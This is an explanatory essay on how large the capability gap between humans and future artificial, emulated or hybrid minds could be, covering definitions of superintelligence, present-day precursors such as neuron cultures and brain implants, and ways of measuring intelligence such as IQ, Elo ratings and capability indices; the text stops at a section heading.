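# How large the capability gap between humans and future artificial or hybrid minds could be

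## In what ways can one mind be more capable than another?

The capability gap is the difference between what humans can do and what future minds, either artificial or part biological and part machine, could do on the same tasks. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued about its possible size since at least the 1960s, mostly in debates about superintelligence. A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers expect future minds to exceed humans by as much as humans exceed ants. Others hold that humans could understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and good enough tools.

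In late 2026 the question became one of company policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 30 essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the essay names no first limit. The essay leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers perplexity an excellent research tool with drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control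 of the future*, reads the whole proposal as a fancy way of setting no limits. That reading is harsh, but a limit "relative to people" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which people, which tasks, and how much time and equipment each side gets.

### Capability, intelligence and power

Capability means what a mind can bring about or work out, given stated time, tools and resources. A patient adult with pencil and paper can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in perhaps half an hour, but would need a computer to do it in ten seconds, so whether the adult "can" multiply them depends on the conditions. A capability gap is the difference in capability between two minds, or two groups of minds, on a stated set of tasks. The same pair may be far apart on one set and level on another.

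Capability depends on intelligence, but also on knowledge, practice, memory, stamina and speed. A bright lawyer cannot take out an appendix, for example, without surgical knowledge and practice. Researchers also disagree about whether intelligence is a single thing. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the idea that machines might design ever more intelligent machines, reports the common view that a general factor lies behind many human cognitive abilities, and the opposing view that this factor is a statistical artefact. Even if the factor is real, abilities that are correlated in people need not be correlated in a machine.

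Chalmers restates the argument without assuming a single quantity called intelligence. He uses two cognitive capacities, meaning any specific abilities on which systems can be compared. Let G be a capacity that amplifies itself: a system with more of it is proportionately better at building systems with more of it still. Programming might be an example. Let H be a capacity people care about for its own sake, such as some kind of reasoning, and suppose that a large enough rise in G always brings some rise in H. If people can build a system with more G than they have, then G and H should both rise from one generation of systems to the next, unless something intervenes. The link between G and each H needs its own defence. Chalmers finds such a link easier to believe in for scientific ability than for happiness, and suspects that intelligence, on some ways of measuring it, would correlate more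 strongly with calculation than with wisdom. A future mind could therefore far exceed humans in some capacities while barely exceeding them in others.

*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, accepts that intelligence is not a single quantity but argues that this should not reassure people much. Human intelligence is also uneven and limited, it argues, yet it took people to the Moon while chimpanzees stayed in the forest. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the gap must be small because intelligence is complicated, but it doesn't help estimate how large the gap would be.

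Power is what a mind can make happen in its circumstances, so it depends on money, equipment, legal authority, allies and access as well as ability. A gifted prisoner may have far more capability than a dull head of state but far less power. People easily confuse the two. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in June 2025 Altman described ChatGPT as "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived" in certain respects. ChatGPT owned nothing, held no office and commanded nobody, but the claim is at least arguable if it refers to the range of questions ChatGPT could answer or the number of people it could answer at once.

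The boundary between ability and resources is not perfectly clean. Chalmers counts someone as having a capacity if they would succeed when sufficiently motivated and in reasonably favourable circumstances. He concedes that a lack of resources might keep a person from using a capacity, or might mean they never had it. One convention for dealing with this is to state the resources in advance and give both sides the same, so that a gap in wealth isn't mistaken for a gap in ability.

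People also dispute how much capability is needed to gain power. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the same companion, cites the Spanish conquistadors, who came to dominate whole societies through a modest lead in technology and planning, with no significant difference in brains. The example supports the claim that a small lead can be decisive. It also shows that groups with the same native intelligence can end up with vastly different amounts of power, so an outcome as lopsided as the conquest of Mexico is little evidence of how much the minds involved differed.

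### Which minds are the candidates?

AI systems, the most familiar candidates, are programs that people write or, more often now, train on data. A brain emulation would be software that reproduces how a particular brain works closely enough to behave as that brain does. A hybrid mind thinks with living and artificial parts together, as a person with a brain implant or a culture of neurons wired to a chip might. Biologically enhanced people would still be made entirely of living tissue, but drugs, surgery, changed genes or better schooling would raise their abilities. Any of these could also work in large groups, and a well-organised group may be more capable than any of its members.

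AI systems and emulations are post-biological minds, meaning they do not run on evolved living tissue. Much of the term's popularity comes from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, argued in 2003 that other civilisations, if there are any, may be far older than ours. He reasoned that over such long periods culture would shape a species more than biology does, and that a culture able to improve its own intelligence would do so, probably by moving from flesh to machines. Dick called the result a postbiological universe. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already used the adjective in 1988 to describe the Earth's future.

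The size of the gap depends partly on how enhanced people and hybrids are counted. Chalmers fixes the human baseline at present standards and counts any system with non-biological components in its thinking as artificial, so a person with a sufficiently powerful implant would be on the more capable side of the gap. OpenAI's proposal lets the human baseline move as people improve. Both choices are defensible.

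### Speed, numbers and quality

The usual way to sort the advantages comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three forms a mind beyond the human level could take.

A mind with a speed advantage does what a human mind does, but faster. The reader's notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quote Bostrom's example of a brain emulation on fast hardware. At ten thousand times the speed of a living brain, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. An eight-hour day would give it eight million hours of thinking, or a little over nine hundred years without a break. *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's reading guide to the chapter, notes that the outside world would seem almost to have stopped to such a mind.

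Minds gain a collective advantage by working together, and the advantage grows with more members or better organisation. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, companies are the nearest thing that exists today, since an aircraft manufacturer, for example, designs machines that no single engineer could. Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for a system whose overall performance would vastly exceed that of every existing system, including any human group, across many general fields.

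Quality is harder to define. In Grace's summary, a mind with this advantage can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster at the tasks they can do. Human language is the standard example. People can discuss next year's harvest or a proof about prime numbers, while chimpanzees have never developed a grammar that would let them do so, however many of them there were and however long they had.

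One of the three advantages can be present without the others. For example, a million ordinary minds and one ordinary mind that runs a million times faster put in the same number of hours of thought per day. If the job is to translate a million unrelated letters, each of which takes a person three hours, both finish in three hours. But if the job is a chain of reasoning that would take one person forty years, and every step depends on the one before, the fast mind needs about twenty-one minutes. The million minds need close to forty years, because most of them can only wait.

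Computer engineers have a formula for the crowd's difficulty, known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *s* of a job has to happen in sequence and *N* workers share the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*).

With *s* at 5 per cent and *N* at a million, the factor is just under 20. Adding another million workers barely changes it. Bostrom makes the same point when he says that collective intelligence excels at problems people can split into parts, solve in parallel and check independently.

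The crowd does better at other jobs. A month-long laboratory experiment takes a month for everyone, and to the fast mind that month would feel like some 82,000 years. In the same month, a million people with a million laboratories could run a million experiments. They would also bring different training and hunches to a problem, whereas a single fast mind with a mistaken idea might only reach the wrong conclusion sooner. If the problem needs an insight that no ordinary mind would ever have, both the crowd and the fast mind fail, while a slower but better mind might solve it quickly.

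Minds can differ in quality as well as speed when time is limited, though there is a serious objection to treating the two as separate. With unlimited time, paper and patience, a person can carry out any procedure a computer can, step by step, so a mind of higher quality would only solve the same problems sooner. Bostrom acknowledges this point in a note. In practice, however, a person cannot carry out a procedure that would take them longer than the age of the universe.

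The candidates do not share these advantages equally. Chalmers observes that, beyond a certain point, emulating a brain more accurately will not produce a more intelligent system. Faster hardware would give emulations a lead in speed, and running many copies would give them a lead in numbers, but a lead in quality would require changing the design.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine and Chalmers's mouse

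The older of the two definitions that have shaped most later discussion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and they would leave human intelligence far behind. Good judged that the machines of 1965 had the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, while people had the advantage in imagination.

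The definition is demanding because it covers every intellectual activity, so a machine that beat everyone at mathematics but wrote poor novels would not qualify. But it leaves open how large a margin counts as "far". It also compares the machine with only one person. A machine could meet the definition and still know less than the world's scientists do collectively, with their libraries and instruments, so the gap between a machine and humanity as a whole is bound to differ from the gap between a machine and the cleverest person.

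Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This definition assumes that mice, people and machines can be placed on a single scale with meaningful distances between them, an assumption Chalmers openly makes to simplify the argument. He also treats speed and intelligence as independent, so making a system faster does not make it more intelligent. Bostrom's emulation of an ordinary person, running a million times faster, would therefore not reach AI+, though it could do a millennium's work in a day. Capability, as defined above, includes what speed makes possible, so a capability gap can be huge where Chalmers would see no gap in intelligence.

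### What "how large" can mean

People who ask how large the gap could be often mean different things. Some may want to know how large it could get in principle, given the laws of physics and the nature of the tasks. Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, although he accepts that physics would keep any runaway growth finite. Altman treats the question as open. AI News quotes him as saying, "We do not know how far beyond human-level intelligence we can go."

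They may instead want a forecast of the gap by some date. In 2026, Altman said that data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than everything outside them by the end of 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*. That claim is about total capacity, so it could come true through the sheer number of systems, even if no single system outclassed a good human expert. Forecasts in this field have a poor record in both directions. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, a view that already looks too cautious.

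Someone asking how large the gap could be may instead want a comparison with a familiar gap, such as the one between a novice and a master or between a mouse and a person. Such a comparison can be wrong even when the estimate of what physics permits is right, because a mind a million times faster than a human's might not differ from it in the way one species differs from another.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Even if the gap could be vast, the actual gap might be small because a disaster intervened or people chose to stop. Chalmers calls such obstacles defeaters and includes disinclination and active prevention among them. Limits of the kind OpenAI proposes would be an example. From here on, the focus is mainly on how large the gap could be in principle and how it compares with the gaps people know, and less on forecasts.

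## Do early forms of post-biological or hybrid minds already exist?

Several existing kinds of system look like early versions of future minds. Some run on silicon, some join living neurons to a computer, and some are organisations of people and machines. A system can be a precursor to later minds in more than one way.

An early device may share the mechanism of a later one. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer designed in the 1830s and never finished, had separate parts for storing numbers and working on them, as modern computers do, though most of the engineers who built the first electronic computers did not work from his plans. A later device may also descend from an earlier one that worked differently, as IBM's computers grew out of its punched-card tabulating business. Two devices may also merely look alike. The Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century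 chess-playing automaton, resembled a chess computer, but a human player sat inside it.

An early system is most useful for estimating the size of the capability gap if later minds will work the same way, because its performance is then some evidence of what they could do. If later minds will only descend from it, it is evidence about how they might be developed. A mere resemblance is evidence of very little.

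### Three maps of minds

In *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane et al., 2026), the complexity researcher Ricard Solé, the biologist Michael Levin and their colleagues try to compare unlike systems without first agreeing on what a mind is. They treat cognition as a capacity to sense, process and act on information, and place systems in three diagrams with three axes each. The positions are only relative, so they can't be used to measure the size of a capability gap.

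The first diagram covers mostly life without nervous systems. Its three axes are the complexity of a system's spatial structure, computation and development. One hybrid in the diagram is a slime mould growing in a maze. The walls restrict the mould's growth so that it settles on short paths between food sources, although the maze contains no information about the solution. Solé and colleagues credit the solution to the mould and the maze together.

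The second diagram plots animals with nervous systems, robots, and AI systems by computational complexity, interaction between agents, and agency. The biohybrids include robots steered by living neurons, and mixed groups of insects and robots in which the robots can sway the group's decisions even when they are the minority. Artificial systems cluster at high computation and low agency, with a wide gap between them and animals.

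Agency has a specific meaning here. Let *V* measure how far a system is from breaking down, and let π be its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. *J*(π) is the total of *V* that the system can expect over some period if it follows π. Agency is then

|∂*J* / ∂π|,

or how much the system's own choices affect its survival. A bacterium that swims the wrong way may starve, so its agency is high. A chess program can lose every game without any effect on whether it still exists tomorrow. This definition makes low agency compatible with enormous capability, and the gap in the diagram is therefore not a gap in what the systems can do.

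The third diagram covers pairs of one human and one AI system. In the text, its axes are the AI's cognitive complexity, the human's control through feedback and the depth of exchange between the two, but the figure shows human cognitive complexity instead of control. A person consulting a simple expert system forms an "instrumental" pair with it, while a person working with a language model as a collaborator forms a "co-operative" one. In "integrated" pairs, perception and decisions are spread across both parties. Solé and colleagues put future brain implants and people very closely tied to a language model in this class. An example of one variety, which they call the "humanbot", would be an isolated person so attached to a chatbot that the exchange amplifies delusions instead of correcting them.

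Large parts of all three diagrams are empty. Solé and colleagues attribute this to accidents of evolution, physical constraints and the limits of what laboratories can build and study, and they see hybrids as the best chance of filling some of the space. That may be right, but the diagrams can't show whether a region is empty because nobody has tried to build a mind there or because no mind could exist there. The gaps also depend on which axes the researchers chose.

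Solé and colleagues are more convincing when they say that it is unclear where a hybrid system ends. Their example is the xenobot, a clump of frog cells less than a millimetre across that researchers shape according to designs from a computer program. Xenobots can swim and push small particles, and some have gathered loose cells into new clumps. Solé and colleagues describe the system as a network that also includes the experimenters, the design software and the laboratory robots. If so, most of the system's capability belongs to the people and the software. The clump itself has no neurons, and it resembles a future mind too little to help us estimate how far such a mind could exceed us.

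### AI models and Lovelock's cyborgs

Current AI models have the best claim to be precursors of post-biological minds. Developers already use them to write software and produce training data for the next models, so later models descend from them in a fairly literal sense. It is less certain that much later minds will work the same way, since nobody knows if they will still be neural networks that learn from large collections of data. But owners will probably be able to copy any mind that runs on ordinary computers, as they can copy current models. A company can run a thousand copies of a model as agents, meaning programs that plan and act with tools, and have them divide up a job and check one another's work. This is an early form of Bostrom's collective advantage, although identical copies tend to make the same mistakes.

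James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia theory that life helps regulate the Earth, made the argument from descent in his book *Novacene* (2019). An extract in Nautilus, *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), sets it out. Lovelock reasons that electronic life could not assemble itself from a planet's raw materials, so organic life has to come first and help bring it into being. He argues that a new kind of being will design and build itself from the AI systems people have now made. He calls these beings cyborgs, but he means beings made entirely of engineered materials, which would be post-biological minds rather than hybrids. He expects them to become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people, and to see us roughly as we see plants.

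Lovelock assumes that machines will at some point take over their own design and that the result will count as Darwinian evolution. But Darwinian evolution selects among random variations, while the beings he describes design themselves. He argues that organic life must come first because the universe looks barren, and electronic life that formed easily would have filled it by now. The universe would also look barren if electronic life never arises at all.

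Lovelock may well be right about ancestry, but that does not support his multiples, which are the weakest part of his argument. He gives no unit of intelligence, so "millions of times" has no clear meaning. He does compare reaction speeds. A single cell responds to a change in light in about a second, and a cyborg might do so in a femtosecond. He calls this a million million times faster, though his own figures give a ratio a thousand times larger. Either way, he is comparing light detectors, and the sensor in a cheap camera also reacts far faster than a cell without understanding anything.

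### Neurons on chips

Cortical Labs, an Australian company, grows neurons on chips covered with electrodes, which record the cells' electrical pulses and send small pulses back. In its best-known experiment, described in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022), cultures of mouse or human neurons played the video game Pong. Eight electrodes signaled the ball's position to the neurons, and activity elsewhere in the dish moved the paddle. The neurons received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation after a miss and a short, regular burst after a hit. The theory is that neurons alter their activity to make their input more predictable. Each chip held about a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*, an essay on the ethics of the work.

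Across 399 sessions, including controls, cultures of human and mouse neurons both sustained longer rallies later in a session than in its first five minutes. Dishes without cells and cultures that received no information about the ball did not improve. The human neurons began worse than the empty dishes and finished slightly ahead of the mouse neurons. The word "sentience" in the paper's title means only that the cells respond to sensory impressions and adapt, and does not imply that they feel anything.

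More recent work has made the learning more reliable, but only with considerable effort. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, had 26 cultures steer a simulated agent towards food on a six-by-six grid. The rate of stimulation indicated whether the smell of food was strongest ahead, to the left, or to the right or behind. A program then counted the pulses in three regions of the chip and moved the agent forward, turned it left or turned it right, depending on which region's activity had risen most. Over about 4,000 hours, the team tried 1,296 ways of delivering the signals and found 12 that produced consistent learning.

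With those settings, the cultures scored 3.6 to 5.6 times as high as a baseline that replayed the neurons' spontaneous activity. They also beat a deep Q-network, a standard program that learns from rewards, by 18 per cent in one test and 25 per cent in another. Chips with culture fluid but no neurons showed almost no learning, and the software did not adapt during a trial, so the improvement came from the cells. The lead over the program is less impressive than it sounds, because both had only 150 steps to learn and programs of this type usually need many more. The task is also simple enough for a three-line rule to solve: turn towards the smell, and go forward when it is ahead. Zhou and colleagues chose an easy task on purpose and say they do not know whether the method will work with richer input.

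Harder games give rougher results. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* describes a demonstration in which 200,000 human neurons clumsily guided a character through the 1993 shooting game, and the character died often. The neurons worked with a learning algorithm, and the pair did better than the algorithm alone. This is about as clear an example as exists of living and artificial systems processing information together, though at a very low level of skill.

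In other laboratories' experiments, software does even more of the work. UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) reports that small balls of mouse brain tissue learned to balance a virtual pole on a cart. After each failure, a reinforcement-learning program chose which neurons to stimulate. The tissue met the researchers' standard for success 46 per cent of the time with this training, against 4.5 per cent with random stimulation. After 45 minutes of rest, its performance had returned to its starting level. In *Neuro-Inspired Visual Pattern Recognition via Biological Reservoir Computing* (2026), cultured mouse neurons served as a "reservoir". Each image disturbed their activity, and software classified the image from the resulting pattern.

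These systems share a mechanism with one possible kind of future hybrid, a computer that uses living cells as components, but so far they give no reason to expect such a computer to be very capable. Cortical Labs' current units hold up to about 800,000 neurons, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the number in a human brain. The cultures also lack the evolved structure, body and lifetime of experience that help a honeybee, with about a million neurons, find its way home across kilometres of countryside. Not all the researchers want their work to lead to such computers. David Haussler, one of the leaders of the Santa Cruz team, says that its aim is to study the brain and treat disease, and that replacing computers with brain tissue would raise serious ethical issues.

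### People with brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface records brain activity and converts it into commands for a device. *Brain-computer interface trials are taking off* (2026) quotes researcher Mariska Vansteensel's estimate that about 150 people have received brain electrodes in such work, more than twice as many as in 2024. More than 30 of them have implants from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink received permission in November 2026 for what the company calls the first American pivotal trial of an implanted interface. A pivotal trial is a late-stage trial that can lead to approval for sale. China has already approved an implant by the Shanghai company Neuracle for commercial use in people with spinal cord injuries, according to Scientific American.

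Brain implants can change a patient's life. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. He used his implant every day for two years without researchers present, and he works full time. Paradromics, an American company, announced in September 2026 that its first participant had talked with her grandchildren by phone, choosing her own words.

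People still communicate more slowly through brain implants than through ordinary speech, which usually runs at around 150 words per minute. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes two people with paralysis who typed at up to 22 words per minute. In 2023 a team led by Edward Chang in San Francisco decoded a woman's attempted speech at 78 words per minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. If a character of English text carries about one bit of information, as Claude Shannon estimated in 1951, typing at 22 words per minute transmits roughly two bits a second and normal speech about fifteen.

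Methods that avoid surgery are less accurate. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) reports an average character error rate of 29 per cent in decoding memorised sentences that healthy volunteers typed while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields of their brains.

Today's neural interfaces connect neurons to electronics, as imagined hybrid minds would, but the person and the device don't think together. The person decides what to say, and the device expresses it. Some speech decoders use a language model to choose the most likely words, but this is a small contribution, like that of predictive text on a phone. Sending signals into the nervous system is not enough to make a hybrid mind either. Surgeons have fitted more than a million cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve, and hardly anyone regards their users as a new kind of mind.

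Some proposed designs would merge brain and machine more closely. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes one in which neurons from a laboratory sit on the surface of the brain and grow into it. Electrodes or a camera would read their activity, and light would send signals back. If this worked, the added neurons might do some processing of their own, but a patent is not evidence that the design would work.

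### Emulations of small brains

Brain emulation starts from a wiring map, which shows every neuron in a brain and the connections between them. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete map of them in 1986. Turning the map into a working simulation of the worm has proved hard, partly because it does not show the strength of each connection, or in many cases whether one neuron excites or inhibits the next. A Chinese team published one of the most detailed attempts in 2024. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons and its body, and the simulated worm zigzags towards food as real worms do. It does not reproduce other behaviours of a living worm, such as laying eggs, avoiding poisons, sleeping and learning.

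In 2024, a large collaboration finished a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. That same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a model of the whole brain in which every neuron follows the same simple equation. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. They also used the model to identify the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Tests on real flies supported most of the predictions. The model has no body, does not learn, and leaves out the chemical signals that change a fly's behaviour when it is hungry or afraid.

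Work on mammals covers only a fragment of the brain. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with some 200,000 cells and more than 500 million connections. A related program predicts how the neurons there respond to new videos, but it was trained mainly on recordings of their activity, not on the wiring. A piece of visual cortex produces no behaviour by itself, so this work cannot yet be compared with the behaviour of a mouse.

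If a full human emulation is ever built, it will probably descend from this work and work the same way. But the present models reproduce only a few reflexes and movements, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. The models show that a wiring map can predict some behaviour, but they can't be used to estimate how fast human emulations would run or how many there could be, because that would depend on the computers.

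### Firms, states and markets

Some people argue that superhuman minds have existed for centuries in the form of organisations. They can point to aircraft manufacturers, whose products no single engineer could create alone, and to states, which can pursue a policy for longer than any official lives. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument for markets in 1945. If a tin mine closes somewhere, the price of tin rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it, though hardly any of them know why. The market has responded to information that no single participant holds.

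A group can reach conclusions that most of its members reject. Suppose three judges must decide whether a contract existed and whether the defendant did what it forbade. The defendant is liable only if the answer to both questions is yes. The first judge answers yes to both, the second only to the first question, and the third only to the second. Two of the three judges answer yes to each question, so a court that votes question by question finds the defendant liable, although two of the three think the defendant is not liable. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases like this to argue that some groups have views of their own.

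The usual reply is that organisations consist of human-level parts and fail at many things that one person can do, such as catching a ball or holding a quick conversation. In 1999 more than 50,000 people voted over the internet on each move of a chess game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. They lost, even though they had a day for each move and advice from strong young players.

A brain also consists of parts far less capable than the whole, which weakens the point about parts. Slow communication better explains the failures. A neuron exchanges signals with thousands of others within milliseconds, while employees mostly talk and write to one another, at perhaps fifteen bits a second. Organisations are therefore precursors of future minds in one respect, because they pool the work of many minds. Teams of AI agents could do the same with much faster links between members. Firms already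 run on computers as well as people, and many would qualify as hybrids if the joint work of a company counts as thinking.

### Does cognition come in degrees?

Whether any of these systems is an early mind depends on an older dispute about what counts as cognition. Solé and colleagues describe two camps. One holds that cognition comes in degrees, since memory, feedback and learning occur in simple forms even in single cells. On this view, a bacterium moving toward sugar and a person reasoning differ in the amount and organisation of their cognition. The other camp holds that cognition begins only when a system has some particular feature, such as a nervous system, the use of symbols, or beliefs and intentions. Its members object that the graded view would make almost any responsive system cognitive, even a thermostat, since it senses the temperature and acts on it.

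On the graded view, early post-biological or hybrid minds already exist, but that conclusion is not very informative because so much else also qualifies as a mind. If there is a threshold, the answer depends on where it lies. Requiring a nervous system might include neurons on a chip but exclude the most able AI model, while requiring symbols would do the reverse. Firms are hard to classify under either test.

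Solé and colleagues lean towards the view that cognition comes in degrees. They report that researchers in their field treat the question as experimental, applying the methods of behavioural science to each strange system and seeing where they help predict what it does. Such experiments can establish what a system can do, but probably not which definition of cognition is correct. Assessing a capability gap requires only the former, because a machine that finds a proof has found it whether or not we call the process cognition. The dispute still matters to the size of the gap, because if cognition has thresholds, future minds might cross one that people have not. Comparing how much of the same ability each side has would then miss the main difference.

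## Can the distance between different kinds of mind be measured?

Public forecasts often express the capability gap as a multiple. Lovelock expected intelligence to reach thousands and then millions of times the human level. In June 2024 Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, told shareholders to expect AI ten thousand times smarter than people within about ten years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil writes in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) that people will merge with machines and expand their intelligence millions of times over. He connects this figure with hardware that runs millions of times faster than brain tissue. The hardware comparison has a clear meaning because operations per second can be counted, but it is a claim about speed. It is much less clear what quantity "ten thousand times smarter" refers to.

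### What a multiple needs

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by what people can sensibly do with the numbers. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Geologists, for example, rank minerals by which can scratch which. Corundum is at 9 and diamond at 10, although diamond is about four times as hard. An interval scale also gives meaningful differences. The step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, which gives a different ratio. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so it is also meaningful to say that one object is twice as long as another.

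Calling one mind ten thousand times smarter than another requires a ratio scale, with a unit of intelligence and a zero that means no intelligence. Such scales are easy to find for single tasks. A laptop can do billions of multiplications a second and a person perhaps one a minute. That makes the laptop tens of billions of times as capable at multiplication, but hardly anyone would call it that many times as intelligent.

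IQ cannot supply the missing unit, because it ranks people against other people. Test designers give the questions to a large sample and convert each raw mark with the formula

IQ = 100 + 15*z*,

where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the person beats the average for their age. Someone with an IQ of 130 has done better than about 98 per cent of people. The number doesn't show how much more that person can do, and someone at 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone at 70.

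There are also too few people to define very high IQ ranks. On the bell curve that test designers assume, about one person in 76 billion would reach an IQ of 200, and only about eight billion people are alive. Son predicted in 2017 that computers would have an IQ of 10,000 within thirty years. That is 660 standard deviations above the average, and the population in which one person would be expected to score that high is a number more than 94,000 digits long.

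IQ questions are useful for humans because people who do well on them tend to do well at some other things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that language models can already beat the human average on such tests, but that this does not establish that the models have the other abilities too.

### Ratings from contests

Chess players and chess programs have Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is higher than another's by *D*, the stronger player's expected score per game is

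1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76 per cent, 400 points gives 91 per cent, and 800 points gives 99 per cent. Every additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, wherever the two players stand on the scale. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change none of the predictions, so this is an interval scale, and a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400.

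The same two minds can be 800 Elo points apart at one game and level at another, because some games limit how large a lead can be. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, so no mind, however intelligent, could earn a higher rating than a careful ten-year-old if both played only careful opponents. In backgammon, the dice narrow the gaps because the weaker player sometimes gets lucky.

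Very wide gaps are hard to measure directly. If one side leads by 1,200 rating points, the other should score about one point in every thousand games. Testers therefore link distant players through a chain of intermediate ones and add up the differences. This works if strength is consistent across opponents, but A can beat B and B can beat C while C's style troubles A. Most of what people want from a mind, such as designing a bridge, is also not a contest. Judges could compare two designs, but the resulting rating would measure the judges' taste.

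### One scale for many tests

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, replaces the opponent with a test. Examiners can use it to compare students who sat different papers, as long as enough other students connect the papers. The research group Epoch AI applies it to AI models in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b*, a standard set of test problems, as

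1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which determines how sharply scores rise near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. This is the same S-shaped curve as Elo's, with a test in place of the other player.

A statistical program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the table of scores. Two benchmarks can have the same difficulty but different slopes. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

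Epoch AI fixes the scale of its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The index is thus intended as an interval scale, and like Elo it has no maximum.

The method can include people because it treats anyone who takes a test as a test-taker. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, includes nine human levels, from the average person to committees of experts. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles and near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single scale cannot fit both patterns, because it requires the tests to have the same order of difficulty for everyone. To get a single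 scale at all, the researchers dropped eight benchmarks that humans find easy, which removed many of the tests on which people would have had the advantage.

They then modelled each test-taker as having four abilities instead of one, naming each ability after the benchmarks that relied on it most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA", meaning old question-answering tests. The four-ability version was far better than the single index at predicting scores that had not been used to fit it. In late August 2026, it placed the leading models above every human level on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but below the human experts on fluid intelligence.

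These placements are fragile. Only 6 per cent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score. The program reached a stable answer only after the researchers built in the assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of its ten runs put the human levels in different places, mostly on the agentic axis. The human lead on legacy QA was largely an artefact, because nobody had run those tests on recent models. Still, the better predictions are decent evidence that people and machines differ in more than one way.

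Every index built from tests also becomes less able to distinguish between minds as their scores approach the maximum. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a test-taker can hardly exceed 93 per cent without cheating, and a mind far more capable than GPT-4.1 would get nearly the same score. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks, but somebody has to be able to write them and recognise the right answers.

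### How long the work would take a person

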